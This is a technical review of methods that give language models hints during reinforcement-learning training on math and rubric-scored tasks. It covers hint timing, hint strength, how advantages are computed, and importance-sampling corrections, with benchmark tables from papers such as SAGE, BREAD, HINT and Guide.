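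This ranking supports the idea that hints should reveal little, but the versions differed in more than how much they revealed. In the "explanation" version, Chen and colleagues replaced the model's wrong rollouts with the explanations, so the model trained on that text instead of reading it in a prompt. Some explanations also contained remarks such as "but the answer is" followed by the number, which make no sense in a response to the plain prompt. The poor result may therefore be due as much to training on the explanations as to how much they revealed.

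A cue can also be hard to distinguish from a plan. One sample question gives the numbers of colored balls that three football teams receive and asks what percentage are yellow balls of one type. The "abstract cue" gives the model a complete plan, which is to add up the yellow balls of that type, divide by the total number of balls and multiply by 100.

Hints from o4-mini gave higher averages for all three models, which is harder to reconcile with a simple rule that hints should reveal less. One problem, for example, is to find the probability that a randomly chosen line cuts a short enough chord from a circle. The policy's own hint is to relate the chord's length to the line's distance from the center. O4-mini's hint reveals more, including both formulas and the step of counting the integer pairs that satisfy the resulting condition.

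The accuracy of the hints may be part of the reason. For a question about how much heat the electrolysis of water can absorb, the policy's hint points to the right subtraction but describes the result as heat that the process must lose, when the process actually absorbs it. O4-mini's hint gives the correct relation. A policy that can't solve a problem may also get the reason for the answer wrong, and its hint will then contain the error. Hints from a stronger model don't always help, though. On a harder collection of competition problems, Llama averaged 4.49% after training with its own hints and 4.00% with o4-mini's, compared with 4.01% for plain GRPO. These scores are so low that the differences may be noise.

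The timing of the hints made a larger difference than their source. On MATH 500, a set of 500 competition problems, Llama scored 56.92% with plain GRPO and 58.04% with NuRL, which starts with a period of plain GRPO and then gives hints only after eight failures. When Chen and colleagues kept the initial period but then gave hints on every problem, Llama scored 53.09%. It scored 56.06% when they skipped the initial period but kept the eight-failure rule, and 53.41% when they gave hints on every problem from the start. Only one of the four hint schedules beat plain GRPO, and the same was true on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

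Chen and colleagues also checked whether NuRL let the model solve new problems or only made it more reliable on those it could already solve. Given 1,024 attempts at each GPQA question, the base Llama model answered 67.2% of the questions correctly at least once, compared with about 64% after plain GRPO training and 69.7% after NuRL. But GPQA is multiple choice, so a model can improve on this measure just by varying its guesses. The training logs for Qwen are more persuasive. With plain GRPO, the share of training problems that Qwen solved at least once per group of rollouts stayed near 66%. With NuRL it rose to about 70%, and it also trended upward in the rollouts generated before any hint was given.

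### The case against partial answers

Wang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Tell the Answer, Truly Guide the Reasoning During RL Rollouts*, examined the training updates and reached a similar view of partial solutions. They argue that a model given part of a solution earns its reward by completing someone else's reasoning, and learns surface patterns instead of the logic. In their experiments with such hints, the training reward rose quickly while accuracy on MATH 500 stalled, so a high reward is poor evidence that hints are working.

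HINT uses a one-sentence hint, ideally under 20 words. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which is much larger than the models being trained, writes it from the question and the answer. Its instructions are to give the non-obvious step that a student would be most likely to miss, without including any part of the answer or the numbers used to calculate it. For the pairs problem, such a hint might be "Can you turn the sum into a product?" As in NuRL, the policy receives the hint only after every rollout without a hint has failed.

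To measure how well outside help fits the policy, Wang and colleagues defined a quantity called affinity. Let $A_t$ be the advantage of token $t$ and $\ell_t$ the logarithm of its importance ratio, which is 0 when the two probabilities agree. Choose a band of width $\delta$ on either side of 0. The first ingredient is the effective update ratio, the share of the total advantage, ignoring signs, that belongs to tokens inside the band:

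$$\mathrm{EUR} = \frac{\sum_{t:\,|\ell_t| \le \delta} |A_t|}{\sum_t |A_t|}$$

The second is update consistency, or UC. This is the standard deviation of $\ell_t$ among the tokens inside the band, with each token weighted by $|A_t|$. Despite its name, a higher UC means a less consistent update. Affinity combines the two:

$$\text{Affinity} = \mathrm{EUR} \cdot \exp\left(-\frac{\mathrm{UC}}{\delta/2}\right)$$

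With $\delta$ = 0.2, a token is inside the band if its importance ratio is between about 0.82 and 1.22. If 90% of the advantage falls inside the band and UC is 0.05, affinity is 0.9 × exp(−0.5), or about 0.55. If only 20% falls inside and UC is 0.1, affinity is 0.2 × exp(−1), or about 0.07. During training, HINT also multiplies the update from each hinted group by a power of the group's affinity, so that groups with a poor fit count for less.

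Wang and colleagues compared HINT with two methods that use solution text. LUFFY adds a complete reference solution to the group as if it were a rollout. BREAD starts rollouts from the first part of the solution, cut to a length at which some rollouts succeed and others fail. With LUFFY and BREAD, the effective update ratio fell to nearly 0.2, so about four-fifths of the advantage belonged to tokens outside the band. With HINT, the ratio stayed much closer to that of plain GRPO.

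HINT also raised the share of valid rollouts over a pass through the training set from 44.8% to 63.7%. Wang and colleagues define a valid rollout as one with correct reasoning steps, but their verifier checks only final answers, so the figure probably counts rollouts with correct answers. Generating a second group of rollouts takes time, so HINT produced fewer rollouts than plain GRPO in eight hours, but it produced 1,485 more valid ones.

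The improvement carried over to tests without hints. The next table gives average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks. The fourth row shows the result of using the one-sentence hints with ordinary GRPO, without the affinity weighting.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 39.9% | 29.0% | 10.6% |
| LUFFY | 40.8% | 30.0% | 11.9% |
| BREAD | 39.9% | 30.4% | 11.8% |
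| One-sentence hints, ordinary GRPO | 42.1% | 32.2% | 12.1% |
| HINT | 42.9% | 33.8% | 12.8% |

Most of the gain comes from the hints and a smaller part from the weighting. The hints helped most on hard problems. On the hardest of MATH 500's five levels, HINT scored 66.4%, while plain GRPO and BREAD both scored 58.2%. On the two easiest levels, BREAD was slightly ahead.

These results suggest that who writes a hint matters less when the hint is one sentence in the prompt. The same 72-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the hints for all three policies, including one from a different family, and all three improved. It also wrote the solutions for LUFFY and BREAD, whose updates fitted the policy badly. But those methods put the solution into the response, and the table has no version with a partial solution in the prompt. So part of HINT's advantage may come from the text's placement, as with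 NuRL's explanations. Wang and colleagues also kept only problems that the large model solved four times out of four, so we don't know how good its hints would be for problems it can't solve.

Their worked example is weaker evidence than it looks. In the problem, 2,009 positive integers can't be written as ma + nb with m and n non-negative, 1776 is one of them, and the task is to find a + b. Without the hint, the model uses the standard formula (a − 1)(b − 1)/2 = 2009, picks a = 42 and b = 99, and answers 141. This is wrong because the formula requires a and b to have no common factor, and both are divisible by 3. With the hint, the model lists all the candidates, discards those with common factors, checks 1776 and gets the correct answer of 133. But the hint is only a question about how many integers can't be written in that form. It points to the formula the model had already used and includes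 nothing about common factors or 1776. A second attempt without any hint might also have reached the correct answer.

### Tasks without a single right answer

A medical question or a writing task has no final number to check, so researchers often score responses with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. A second model checks whether the response meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. *Experience is the Best Teacher* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turns the unmet criteria into hints with a method called HeRL.

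In HeRL, the policy first writes seven responses to the plain prompt. HeRL selects the highest-scoring response that fails at least one criterion, on the theory that a nearly correct response is easier to fix than a poor one. It then gives the policy this draft, with the criteria it met and missed, and the policy makes the smallest changes that would satisfy the missed ones. HeRL adds the best revision to the seven originals as the eighth response in the group. A draft also earns a bonus equal to 5% of the improvement its revision achieved, to encourage drafts that are easy to improve.

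In one training example, the question is how house music and EDM use piano chords, and the answer has to follow seven rules. Qwen2.5-7B met six of them and scored 6/7, but its answer was shorter than the required 150 to 200 words. When told this, it added two sentences and scored 1. If it had started again, it would have had to rediscover how to meet the other six rules.

The example also shows how much the method depends on the judge. One rule requires headings named "House" and "EDM". As printed, the draft has only table rows with those labels, but the judge marked the rule as met, so the hint included an instruction to leave that part unchanged.

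How much these hints reveal depends on the task. The seven rules were already in the question, so the comment only identified the one the model had missed. For the medical training set, GPT-4o wrote a separate rubric for each question, which the plain prompt doesn't include. An unmet criterion can therefore reveal to the model what a good answer should contain, much as part of a reference solution would.

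Zhang and colleagues compared HeRL with ordinary reinforcement learning, using the same rubrics and eight responses per question for each method. Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 31.6% to 39.7% on IFBench, which tests following precise instructions, and from 30.5% to 34.3% on HealthBench, a medical test. Its score on writing tasks, which were not in the training data, rose from 54.8% to 59.1%. For the stronger Qwen3-4B, the gains over ordinary training were mostly between one and four points.

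Training on the revisions could still hurt the policy, even though it had written every word of them. In one version, Zhang and colleagues trained on each revision as if it were a response to the plain prompt. Qwen3-4B then scored 66.2% on writing, compared with 83.9% after ordinary training. When they kept the draft and comments in context during the update, it scored 85.3%. HeRL also needs good rubrics, which they describe as scarce and expensive to create, and a fixed rubric can't adapt as the model's weaknesses change.

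### Ideas that are obvious only in hindsight

A hint can be short, accurate and in the policy's own words and still suffer from hindsight bias, as the advice to add 144 did in the pairs problem. In *Learning to Plan by Looking Back*, Simon, Eble and Radons design a training loop to address this problem, though they have not yet tested it. The loop is for proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step.

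One model learns to extract the idea behind a known proof, to predict such an idea from the problem alone, and to write a proof guided by an idea. The second task is the one that matters at test time, when there is no known proof, and it is also where hindsight bias does harm. Each idea has two versions, a detailed plan and a shorter summary, and the paper calls the pair a hierarchy.

A larger model writes the first 15,000 hierarchies. It is told not to retell the proof step by step or rely on facts that appear only partway through, unless the starting point already suggests those facts. It must also add a sentence explaining why someone could plausibly have chosen the plan at the start. After that, the model in training extracts the ideas itself, and its instructions include a shorter warning about hindsight.

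For each further problem, the model writes four hierarchies and tries to prove the theorem with each one, without seeing the original proof. If it succeeds with a proof of $k$ steps, the hierarchy's score is

$$1 + \frac{1}{k} - 0.001 \times \max\left(0,\; L_{\text{short}} - \tfrac{1}{2} L_{\text{detailed}}\right)$$

where the two $L$s are the lengths of the summary and the detailed plan in characters. A five-step proof earns 1.2. If the plan has 400 characters and the summary 300, the summary is 100 over the limit, which costs 0.1 and leaves 1.1. A hierarchy that leads to no proof gets zero or less. The loop keeps the best of the four if it scores at least 0.5, along with the proof that the model found.

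The score rewards ideas that lead to short proofs, but it doesn't measure whether the model could have found them unaided. It may favor ideas the model could not have found, since a plan that reveals the decisive trick is more likely to produce a proof than one that only suggests where to look. The main protection against hindsight bias is therefore the instructions in the prompt. Measuring how probable the idea is when the model sees only the problem would be a more direct test. The loop already trains the model to predict the idea from the problem, so this test would need little extra machinery.

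## Choosing which prompts get a hint and how much it reveals

Even a well-written hint doesn't help if the model can already solve the problem, and it can do harm if it reveals too much. Each time a prompt comes up in training, the program therefore has to determine whether to add a hint and how much it should reveal.

### When to give a hint

Most methods, including NuRL and HINT, add a hint only after a whole group of rollouts without hints, usually eight, has failed.

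Eight failures are a rough test of difficulty, since a problem the model solves 5% of the time will trigger a hint on about two-thirds of visits. Early in training, the model may also fail because it has not yet learned to write its answer in the required format.

For this reason, *Scaf-GRPO* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives no hints during the first 15% of training. With this delay, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 50.9% on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with about 46% with hints from the start and 45.2% with plain GRPO. Delays of anywhere from 10% to 40% of the run gave similar results.

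### Why a hint can be too strong

A useful hint makes some rollouts succeed while others still fail. A success rate of 99% is no more informative than one of 1%, because all eight rollouts will be correct 92% of the time (0.99^8).

Liao and colleagues prove that a mixed group is most likely when the success rate is one half. The rate doesn't need to be exact, because any rate between 30% and 70% gives a mixed group at least 94% of the time.

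They also show that hints of uneven strength are wasteful. Suppose one hint for a problem gives a success rate of 5% and another gives 95%. Each produces a mixed group only 34% of the time, so alternating between them does too. A single hint with a 50% success rate, the same average, produces a mixed group 99% of the time. They therefore use one hint per prompt in each pass through the training set.

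This calculation doesn't distinguish between two hints that produce the same success rate. A short plan and a nearly complete solution might both give 50% if the model often makes mistakes in the final arithmetic. Researchers usually prefer the hint that reveals less, because the model then has to do more of the work it will have to do without a hint.

### SAGE

Liao and colleagues built their method, SAGE, around this idea. Its hints have four strength levels, from 0 (no hint) to 3. The policy writes the hints itself from a reference solution and is instructed never to reveal the final answer.

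One of their examples asks for the sum of all bases b > 9 in which the numeral 17 divides the numeral 97. In ordinary notation, these numbers are b + 7 and 9b + 7. Since 9(b + 7) − (9b + 7) = 56, b + 7 must divide 56, which leaves b = 21 and b = 49, and the sum is 70. The hints reveal progressively more of this:

- **Level 1:** Write both numerals as expressions in b and turn the condition into a statement about a simple linear expression.
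- **Level 2:** If b + 7 divides 9b + 7, it also divides any combination of the two in which b cancels.
- **Level 3:** The numbers are b + 7 and 9b + 7. Subtract 9(b + 7) from the second, then list the divisors of the constant that remains.

The formal version of SAGE uses a collapse test, c(x), which is 1 if all the plain rollouts for problem x receive the same reward and 0 otherwise. The test determines the distribution from which the program draws the level ℓ:

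$$p(\ell \mid x) = \begin{cases} \delta_0 & \text{if } c(x) = 0 \\ p(\ell) & \text{if } c(x) = 1 \end{cases}$$

Here δ₀ puts all the probability on level 0, so a prompt with a mixed group never gets a hint. For the other prompts, whoever runs the training can choose the distribution over levels, p(ℓ). The policy then writes a hint of the strength drawn from p(ℓ).

The algorithm that Liao and colleagues ran differs in two ways. First, it gives hints only when every rollout fails, because the collapse test, taken literally, would also give hints for problems that the model solves eight times out of eight. Second, it tries the hint levels in order instead of drawing one at random. After eight failures without a hint, it generates eight rollouts with a level-1 hint. If those all fail too, it tries level 2 and then level 3. It trains on the first group that contains a success and discards the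 earlier ones.

SAGE never returns to a lower hint level within a step. If the level-1 hint turns eight failures into eight successes, it keeps the all-correct group, which provides no learning signal.

SAGE-Light, a version that uses less compute, generates only one group per prompt. It raises a prompt's level by one if the success rate in the previous pass was below 35%. This makes it slow to react. The main runs made only about four passes through the training set, so a prompt could reach level 3 only on the last full pass. SAGE-Light also never lowers a level, even if the model can now solve the prompt without the hint.

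The next table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, without hints. Liao and colleagues ran Scaf-GRPO themselves, using its published code.

| | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 17.8% | 37.8% | 65.8% |
| Plain GRPO | 21.9% | 41.1% | 68.7% |
| Scaf-GRPO | 21.5% | 41.0% | 68.5% |
| SAGE-Light | 23.0% | 41.9% | 68.9% |
| SAGE | 23.9% | 42.3% | 70.0% |

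SAGE beat plain GRPO by 1.2 to 2.0 points. It also gained 0.7 to 1.2 points on two tests that go beyond mathematics. Every method ran for 500 steps, but SAGE took 2.3 times as long as plain GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B, so some of its advantage may come from the extra sampling. The figures also come from the best of the checkpoints saved every 50 steps, which somewhat inflates the results for all the methods.

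A separate experiment used the 4,500 prompts that Qwen3-4B had never solved. Choosing the hint level adaptively gave an average of 59.2%, compared with 58.3% for using level 2 throughout. In shorter runs with a single level, level 1 gave 56.7%, level 2 56.4% and level 3 57.1%, while training without hints gave 54.1%. Hints clearly helped, but these results give little reason to prefer weak ones, at least on very hard problems and with hints that never include the answer.

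### Searching for the right strength

*BREAD* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) can shorten a hint that reveals too much. It divides an expert's solution into ten parts and, if eight rollouts without a hint all fail, shows the model the first five parts. If all eight new rollouts fail, it reveals more, and if all eight succeed, it reveals less. Each try halves the remaining range, and the search stops at the first group with both successes and failures. In the original version, the revealed parts follow the question in the prompt and are the same for every rollout in the final group.

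The search can help with the earlier example of a proof that needs ten ideas, each with a one-in-ten chance of being found. With eight ideas revealed, the model succeeds once in a hundred attempts, and a group of eight attempts is mixed only 8% of the time. With nine revealed, it succeeds once in ten attempts, and the group is mixed 57% of the time. Once the model reliably finds the last idea, the search can settle on a shorter opening, and the model can start to learn the ninth.

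There isn't always a good place to cut the solution. When counting the pairs with 1/x + 1/y = 1/12, the model might always fail unless the hint includes the step of adding 144, and then always succeed. Some models may also fail even when given the whole solution, a limitation that Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

BREAD used hints for 36.7% of the samples from NuminaMath-CoT, a large set of competition problems, and 19.1% of those from the easier MATH. After training on NuminaMath-CoT, Qwen2.5-3B scored 64.7% with BREAD, compared with 47.5% with plain GRPO and 53.7% with fine-tuning on the expert solutions followed by GRPO. On MATH, though, fine-tuning followed by GRPO did about as well, scoring 84.6% to BREAD's 84.3%.

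Scaf-GRPO uses a longer series of hints but tries each one only once. DeepSeek-R1 writes three tiers of hints from the reference solution: the knowledge required, a plan, and the solution steps. Each tier has four items, which the program reveals cumulatively, so the model may see one fact, then two, and so on up to four before it sees the first item of the plan. The model gets one rollout per hint, up to twelve in total, and the search stops at the first success. The successful rollout replaces one of the eight failed rollouts generated without hints.

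With only one rollout per hint, the search doesn't reliably show how much help the model needed. Suppose the model solves a problem 5% of the time and the hints make no difference. After eight failed attempts without a hint, twelve attempts with hints still have a 46% chance of producing a success, and the program would attribute it to whichever hint the model had. The last hint can also contain the answer. In the example in DeepSeek-R1's prompt, about a right triangle with sides of 3 and 4, the fourth solution step ends with c = 5.

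Zhang and colleagues tested the tiers by removing them from Scaf-GRPO one at a time. Qwen2.5-Math-7B then averaged between 48.0% and 49.2%, compared with 50.9% for the full version. It averaged 48.4% with only the solution tier, and 47.7% when each tier's hint was shown all at once. These results favor gradual hints, but the evidence is weak. The averages give AIME, with its 30 problems, as much weight as benchmarks with hundreds, and each score comes from one response per problem. Removing the solution tier lowered the average by 2.9 points, and about half of that drop came from three problems on AIME 2025.

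The overall benefit is also in doubt. In the original experiments, Scaf-GRPO raised Llama-3.2-3B's average from 26.1% with plain GRPO to 28.8%. Liao and colleagues found that it did slightly worse than plain GRPO with the same model. They used GPT-5.2 to write the hints and didn't select problems by difficulty, whereas about half of the problems in Scaf-GRPO's original training set were ones the model had failed in all eight attempts.

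### Setting the strength from estimated difficulty

ADHint avoids a search by calculating the hint's length from the plain success rate. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *ADHint*, generate eight plain rollouts and define the difficulty as 1 minus their average reward. The fraction of the solution to reveal is then

$$w = w_{\max}\,(1 - \bar R_{\text{plain}}) + \sigma$$

where $\sigma$ is a little random noise. With $w_{\max}$ = 0.2, the value in most of their experiments, a problem with two successes in eight gets the first 15% of a solution, and one with no successes gets the first 20%. The policy then generates eight more rollouts that continue from this opening. Every prompt goes through both stages, so there is no trigger, although the easiest problems get almost no hint.

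Their tests on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which also reads images, are some of the clearest evidence that hints can be too strong. The table gives average accuracy over six benchmarks, first with one response per problem and then averaged over eight responses per problem.

| Largest fraction revealed | One response | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain GRPO) | 56.5% | 57.2% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 59.2% |
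| 40% | 58.0% | 56.8% |
| 60% | 56.2% | 57.2% |

Hints at 60% gave no benefit over plain GRPO. At 20%, 50% to 70% of the hinted rollouts succeeded, a range in which nearly every group contains both successes and failures.

### Comparing hinted rollouts with plain ones

ADHint uses all sixteen rollouts in the update. The simplest way to compute their advantages is to pool them into one group. Suppose one of the eight plain rollouts and six of the eight hinted ones succeed. The pooled average reward is 7/16, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of +1.13 and each wrong one gets −0.88. The advantage averages +0.63 over the hinted rollouts and −0.63 over the plain ones.

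As with TELL's mix of labelled and unlabelled rollouts, that difference comes entirely from the extra help. The update therefore reinforces what the model does with a hint and discourages what it does without one. If hinted and unhinted rollouts were in separate groups, the advantages would average zero within each group, and a hinted rollout would have to score above the hinted average to earn a positive advantage.

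Scaf-GRPO takes pooling to an extreme by grouping one hinted success with seven plain failures. The success gets an advantage of +2.65, and each failure gets −0.38. The program computes each rollout's update with the prompt that produced it, so this group's direct updates on the plain prompt are all negative. SAGE and BREAD avoid the problem by giving every rollout in a group the same hint.

ADHint keeps the pooled group but rescales the advantages:

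$$\tilde A_i = \left(\frac{\bar R_{\text{all}}}{\bar R_{\text{own}}}\right)^{s_i} A_i$$

Here $A_i$ is the pooled advantage, $\bar R_{\text{all}}$ is the average reward of all sixteen rollouts, and $\bar R_{\text{own}}$ is the average for rollouts of the same kind, hinted or plain. The exponent $s_i$ is +1 for a positive advantage and −1 otherwise. A success counts for more if it was unlikely, and a failure counts for more if success was likely. In the example, this gives:

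| | Number | Pooled advantage | ADHint's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, correct | 1 | +1.13 | +3.97 |
| Plain, wrong | 7 | −0.88 | −0.25 |
| Hinted, correct | 6 | +1.13 | +0.66 |
| Hinted, wrong | 2 | −0.88 | −1.51 |

The single plain success now carries as much weight as the six hinted successes together. If no plain rollout succeeds, the formula gives the plain failures a weight of zero, so only the hinted rollouts affect the update.

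However, the correction is incomplete. If all eight plain rollouts fail and all eight hinted ones succeed, each hinted rollout still gets +0.5. Each would get zero if the hinted rollouts were grouped separately, so some of the credit comes just from having had the hint.

In a training run with ordinary pooling, Zhang and colleagues saw the reward on hinted rollouts rise while the reward on plain ones collapsed. Yet the pooled version of ADHint scored 57.7% on both measures in the final tests, below the full method but above plain GRPO. A model that had lost the ability to work without hints seems unlikely to score that high, so the tested checkpoint may have come from before the collapse.

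### Fixing the strength or recomputing it

All these methods adjust the hint as the model changes, but that may not always be best. *Learning from Unreachable Rewards* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared adjusting the hint with keeping it fixed in a system that recommends products. The system represents each product as a sequence of four tokens that run from a broad category to the specific item. The model reads a customer's history and generates the four tokens of the next purchase, and it gets a reward only if all four are right.

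A hint in this system is the first one, two or three correct tokens. Before reinforcement learning starts, the program finds the fewest tokens the model needs to get the product right at least once in 16 candidates. It keeps that number, the hint's depth, for the whole run. By the end of training, about 12% of groups were zero-signal for art supplies and 17% for musical instruments, compared with 55% and 63% without hints.

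Recommendations improved much less than you might expect from those figures, so making groups informative doesn't guarantee that the model learns much from them. For instruments, the customer's next purchase was among the model's top ten suggestions 11.8% of the time, with or without hints. It was among the top 50 in 19.9% of cases with hints and 16.8% without.

Fixing the hint depth at the start also worked better than recomputing it during training on most measures, though recomputing was slightly better on a few that count only the top suggestions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that recomputing keeps redirecting training toward whichever examples are currently hardest. The objective then shifts as the model changes, and the model may adapt too closely to unstable examples. A fixed depth gives a steadier target and needs fewer rollouts.

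They offer this as an interpretation and did not test it separately. The experiment used one 3-billion-parameter model and four-token answers, so hints could have only three lengths. Training lasted only two passes through the data, so a depth chosen at the start had little time to become outdated.

Liao and colleagues found the opposite for hints in words. On the 4,500 hard prompts, with the level fixed at 2, hints that the policy rewrote during training led to 58.3%, compared with 55.4% for hints it wrote once at the start. Part of the difference came from variety, since rotating among ten prewritten hints gained 0.9 points. That run made about eleven passes through its prompts, which gave the original hints more time to become outdated. This experiment also varied the wording of hints, while the other varied their length, so both results could hold.

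### The cost in extra rollouts

The methods differ widely in how much they spend on a prompt after the plain group fails.

| Method | Most extra rollouts for a hard prompt | Reported cost of training |
|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 24 (eight at each of three levels) | 2.3 times the hours of plain GRPO |
| SAGE-Light | None | 1.2 times |
| BREAD | 32 (eight at each of up to four cuts) | About 75% less computation to match the best rival |
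| Scaf-GRPO | 12 (one for each hint) | 1.5 times, as measured by Liao and colleagues |
| ADHint | 8, on every prompt | 1.25 times, with 16 rollouts per prompt for both methods |
| Fixed depth in recommendation | None, after up to 64 candidates per example beforehand | Not reported |

The hours depend on the model and the data, so the last column allows only a loose comparison. Scaf-GRPO, for instance, needed hints for 17.4% of samples in its original experiments and reached its best checkpoint in 12 hours, compared with 13 for plain GRPO. BREAD's saving is an estimate of arithmetic operations, in which generating a token counts the same as reading one. In practice, generation takes most of the time, so the saving in hours may be smaller.

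The extra rollouts could also go to the plain prompt, without a hint. For a problem with a 1% success rate, 24 more plain attempts have only a 21% chance of producing at least one success. For a problem with a 5% success rate, the chance is 71%.

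## Updating the model with or without the hint in view

When a hinted rollout succeeds, the training program has to decide which prompt to credit it to. The policy wrote the rollout after reading both the problem x and the hint h, but people will give the finished model x alone. For a rollout y with advantage A, there are three ways to compute the update:

- The hinted update keeps the hint in the prompt: $A\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x,h)$
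- The corrected update removes the hint and multiplies by an importance ratio to make up for the mismatch: $\dfrac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x,h)}\,A\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)$
- The uncorrected update removes the hint and leaves out the ratio: $A\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)$

Here π_old is the policy as it was when it generated the rollout. (Other methods use the hinted model as a teacher, whose probabilities the plain model learns to match token by token.)

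In the earlier problem of counting the pairs with 1/x + 1/y = 1/12, suppose the policy gives the token "144" a probability of 0.9 with a strong hint and 0.003 without it. It gives an ordinary word in the same rollout 0.99 with the hint and 0.95 without it. A language model computes a score for every next token and converts the scores to probabilities. An update with an advantage of +1 raises the score of the token in the rollout by an amount proportional to 1 minus its probability, multiplied by the ratio if the update uses one.

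| | Ordinary word | "144" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability with the hint | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Probability without the hint | 0.95 | 0.003 |
| Push from the hinted update (on the hinted prompt) | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Push from the corrected update, with one ratio per token | 0.048 | 0.0033 |
| Push from the uncorrected update | 0.05 | 0.997 |

The uncorrected update pushes hardest on the token that the hint supplied. The corrected update pushes that token 300 times less.

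### Keeping the hint

SAGE, BREAD and most of the other methods described so far use the hinted update. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes using the same prompt for sampling and training as a key design principle of such methods. The update is then on-policy, meaning the policy trains on its own samples for that prompt. The importance ratio starts at 1, as in ordinary GRPO, and the usual clipping works as intended.

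The drawback is that the formula contains π(y|x, h) but not π(y|x), so performance on the plain prompt can improve only because the same weights process both prompts. A model that practises factoring and counting divisors with a hint will probably do both better without one, but it gets no practice at thinking of 144, because the hint supplied it. Agrawal and colleagues call this carry-over to the plain prompt back-generalization, a term from earlier work, and stress that it isn't guaranteed.

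Xia and colleagues' own method, HiLL, keeps the hinted update but trains a second model to write better hints. For each correct rollout, HiLL computes log π(y|x, h) − log π(y|x) and gives the hint writer less reward when this difference is large. The corrected update instead compares the same two probabilities to weight the rollout.

### Correcting for the missing hint

Importance sampling is a standard way to estimate an average under one distribution from samples of another. If a response has a probability of 0.1% without the hint and 20% with it, it turns up 200 times too often among the hinted rollouts, so each copy should count for 1/200. In general,

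$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid x,h)}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x,h)}\,f(y)\right]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[f(y)\big]$$

for any quantity f, provided the hint doesn't reduce the probability of any relevant response to zero. With this ratio, hinted rollouts give the right gradient for the plain prompt on average.

The ratio for a whole rollout is the product of the ratios for its tokens, so small differences in probability compound. Suppose a rollout has 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.99 with the hint and 0.95 without it. Every token is likely under both prompts, but the ratio for the rollout is (0.95/0.99)^200, or about 0.00026. About 3,800 such rollouts would have the same total weight as one rollout with a ratio of 1. The ratio shrinks further as rollouts get longer, and real reasoning often runs to thousands of tokens.

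Other rollouts can get far too much weight. For example, a hint about factoring makes the model less likely to solve the pairs problem by trial and error. If that method is 50 times rarer with the hint, a hinted rollout that uses trial and error gets a weight of 50. The estimated gradient is therefore close to zero on most steps and occasionally very large.

More sampling would reduce this noise, but the gradient would still be small because an exact correction reproduces the gradient for the plain prompt, which is proportional to p, the success rate without the hint. Agrawal and colleagues prove that the average ratio is p/q for successful hinted rollouts and (1 − p)/(1 − q) for failed ones, where q is the success rate with the hint. If p is 0.001 and q is 0.5, successes get an average weight of 0.002 and failures get 1.998.

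They see this as a sensible way to assign credit. The model gets little credit for a success it owes to the hint and a larger penalty for a failure despite the hint. They also point out that the failures still produce an update when p is close to zero. But those penalties nearly cancel out on average, because almost every plain response is a failure and the policy can't make all its responses less likely at once.

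### One ratio per token

In practice, researchers give each token its own ratio, as ordinary GRPO does. Each token in the 200-token example then gets a weight of 0.96, so the update is almost at full strength. But the update is no longer exact, because a token's ratio accounts for how likely that token was after the preceding text and not for how unlikely the preceding text was without the hint. Agrawal and colleagues' proof that the correction is unbiased covers only whole-response ratios.

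The token "144" has probability 0.9 with the hint and 0.003 without it, so its weight is 0.003/0.9, or about 0.0033. Once "144" is in the response, the factoring that follows is likely with or without the hint, so those tokens keep nearly all their weight. As a result, the model gets plenty of training in how to finish the solution but very little in the step it was missing.

Clipping does not fix this. With the usual band of 0.8 to 1.2, GRPO computes the ratio times the advantage, both with and without clipping, and uses the lower of the two results. The effect depends on the sign of the advantage:

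| | Ratio below 0.8 | Ratio above 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive advantage | The small weight stays | No update |
| Negative advantage | No update | The large weight stays |

In a correct rollout, "144" therefore keeps its weight of 0.0033. Clipping limits large ratios in correct rollouts but not in wrong ones, so it removes only part of the noise.

### Guide

*Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models* (Nath, Lau and colleagues, 2025) introduced Guide, a method that uses per-token ratios. GPT-4o reads a human-written solution and writes three to five increasingly direct hints. It is instructed to leave out calculations that would replace the student's reasoning. If every rollout without hints fails on a problem, the policy generates an equal number with them. Guide pools the two sets to compute advantages and applies the ratio to the hinted rollouts.

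Training was unstable when Nath and colleagues put the old policy's plain-prompt probability in the denominator, which amounts to using the uncorrected update. With the right denominator, training still diverged after about 50 steps until they removed clipping. They suggest that clipping inflated the small ratios of hinted tokens. But the table above shows that the clipping formula doesn't inflate these ratios for a correct rollout, so it remains unclear why removing clipping helped.

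They also tried to give more weight to tokens with low ratios. Their extra factor is

$$f(w)=\frac{1}{P_{90}+w}$$

where w is the token's ratio and P₉₀ is the 90th percentile of the ratios in the rollout. If P₉₀ is 1, the factor is about 0.51 for the ordinary word and nearly 1 for "144". Multiplying the ratios by these factors roughly doubles the relative weight of "144", but the ordinary word still has almost 150 times as much. The gains in preliminary tests were modest, and Nath and colleagues don't present them as a firm endorsement.

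The next table gives average accuracy without hints on seven mathematics benchmarks. The models are from the Qwen2.5 family, and the token limit is the context length.

| | One answer: GRPO | One answer: Guide | Any of 16: GRPO | Any of 16: Guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, 4K tokens | 49.3% | 51.0% | 67.1% | 70.2% |
| 7B, 8K tokens | 49.3% | 49.6% | 68.4% | 72.2% |
| 32B, 8K tokens | 52.9% | 56.3% | 71.8% | 74.1% |

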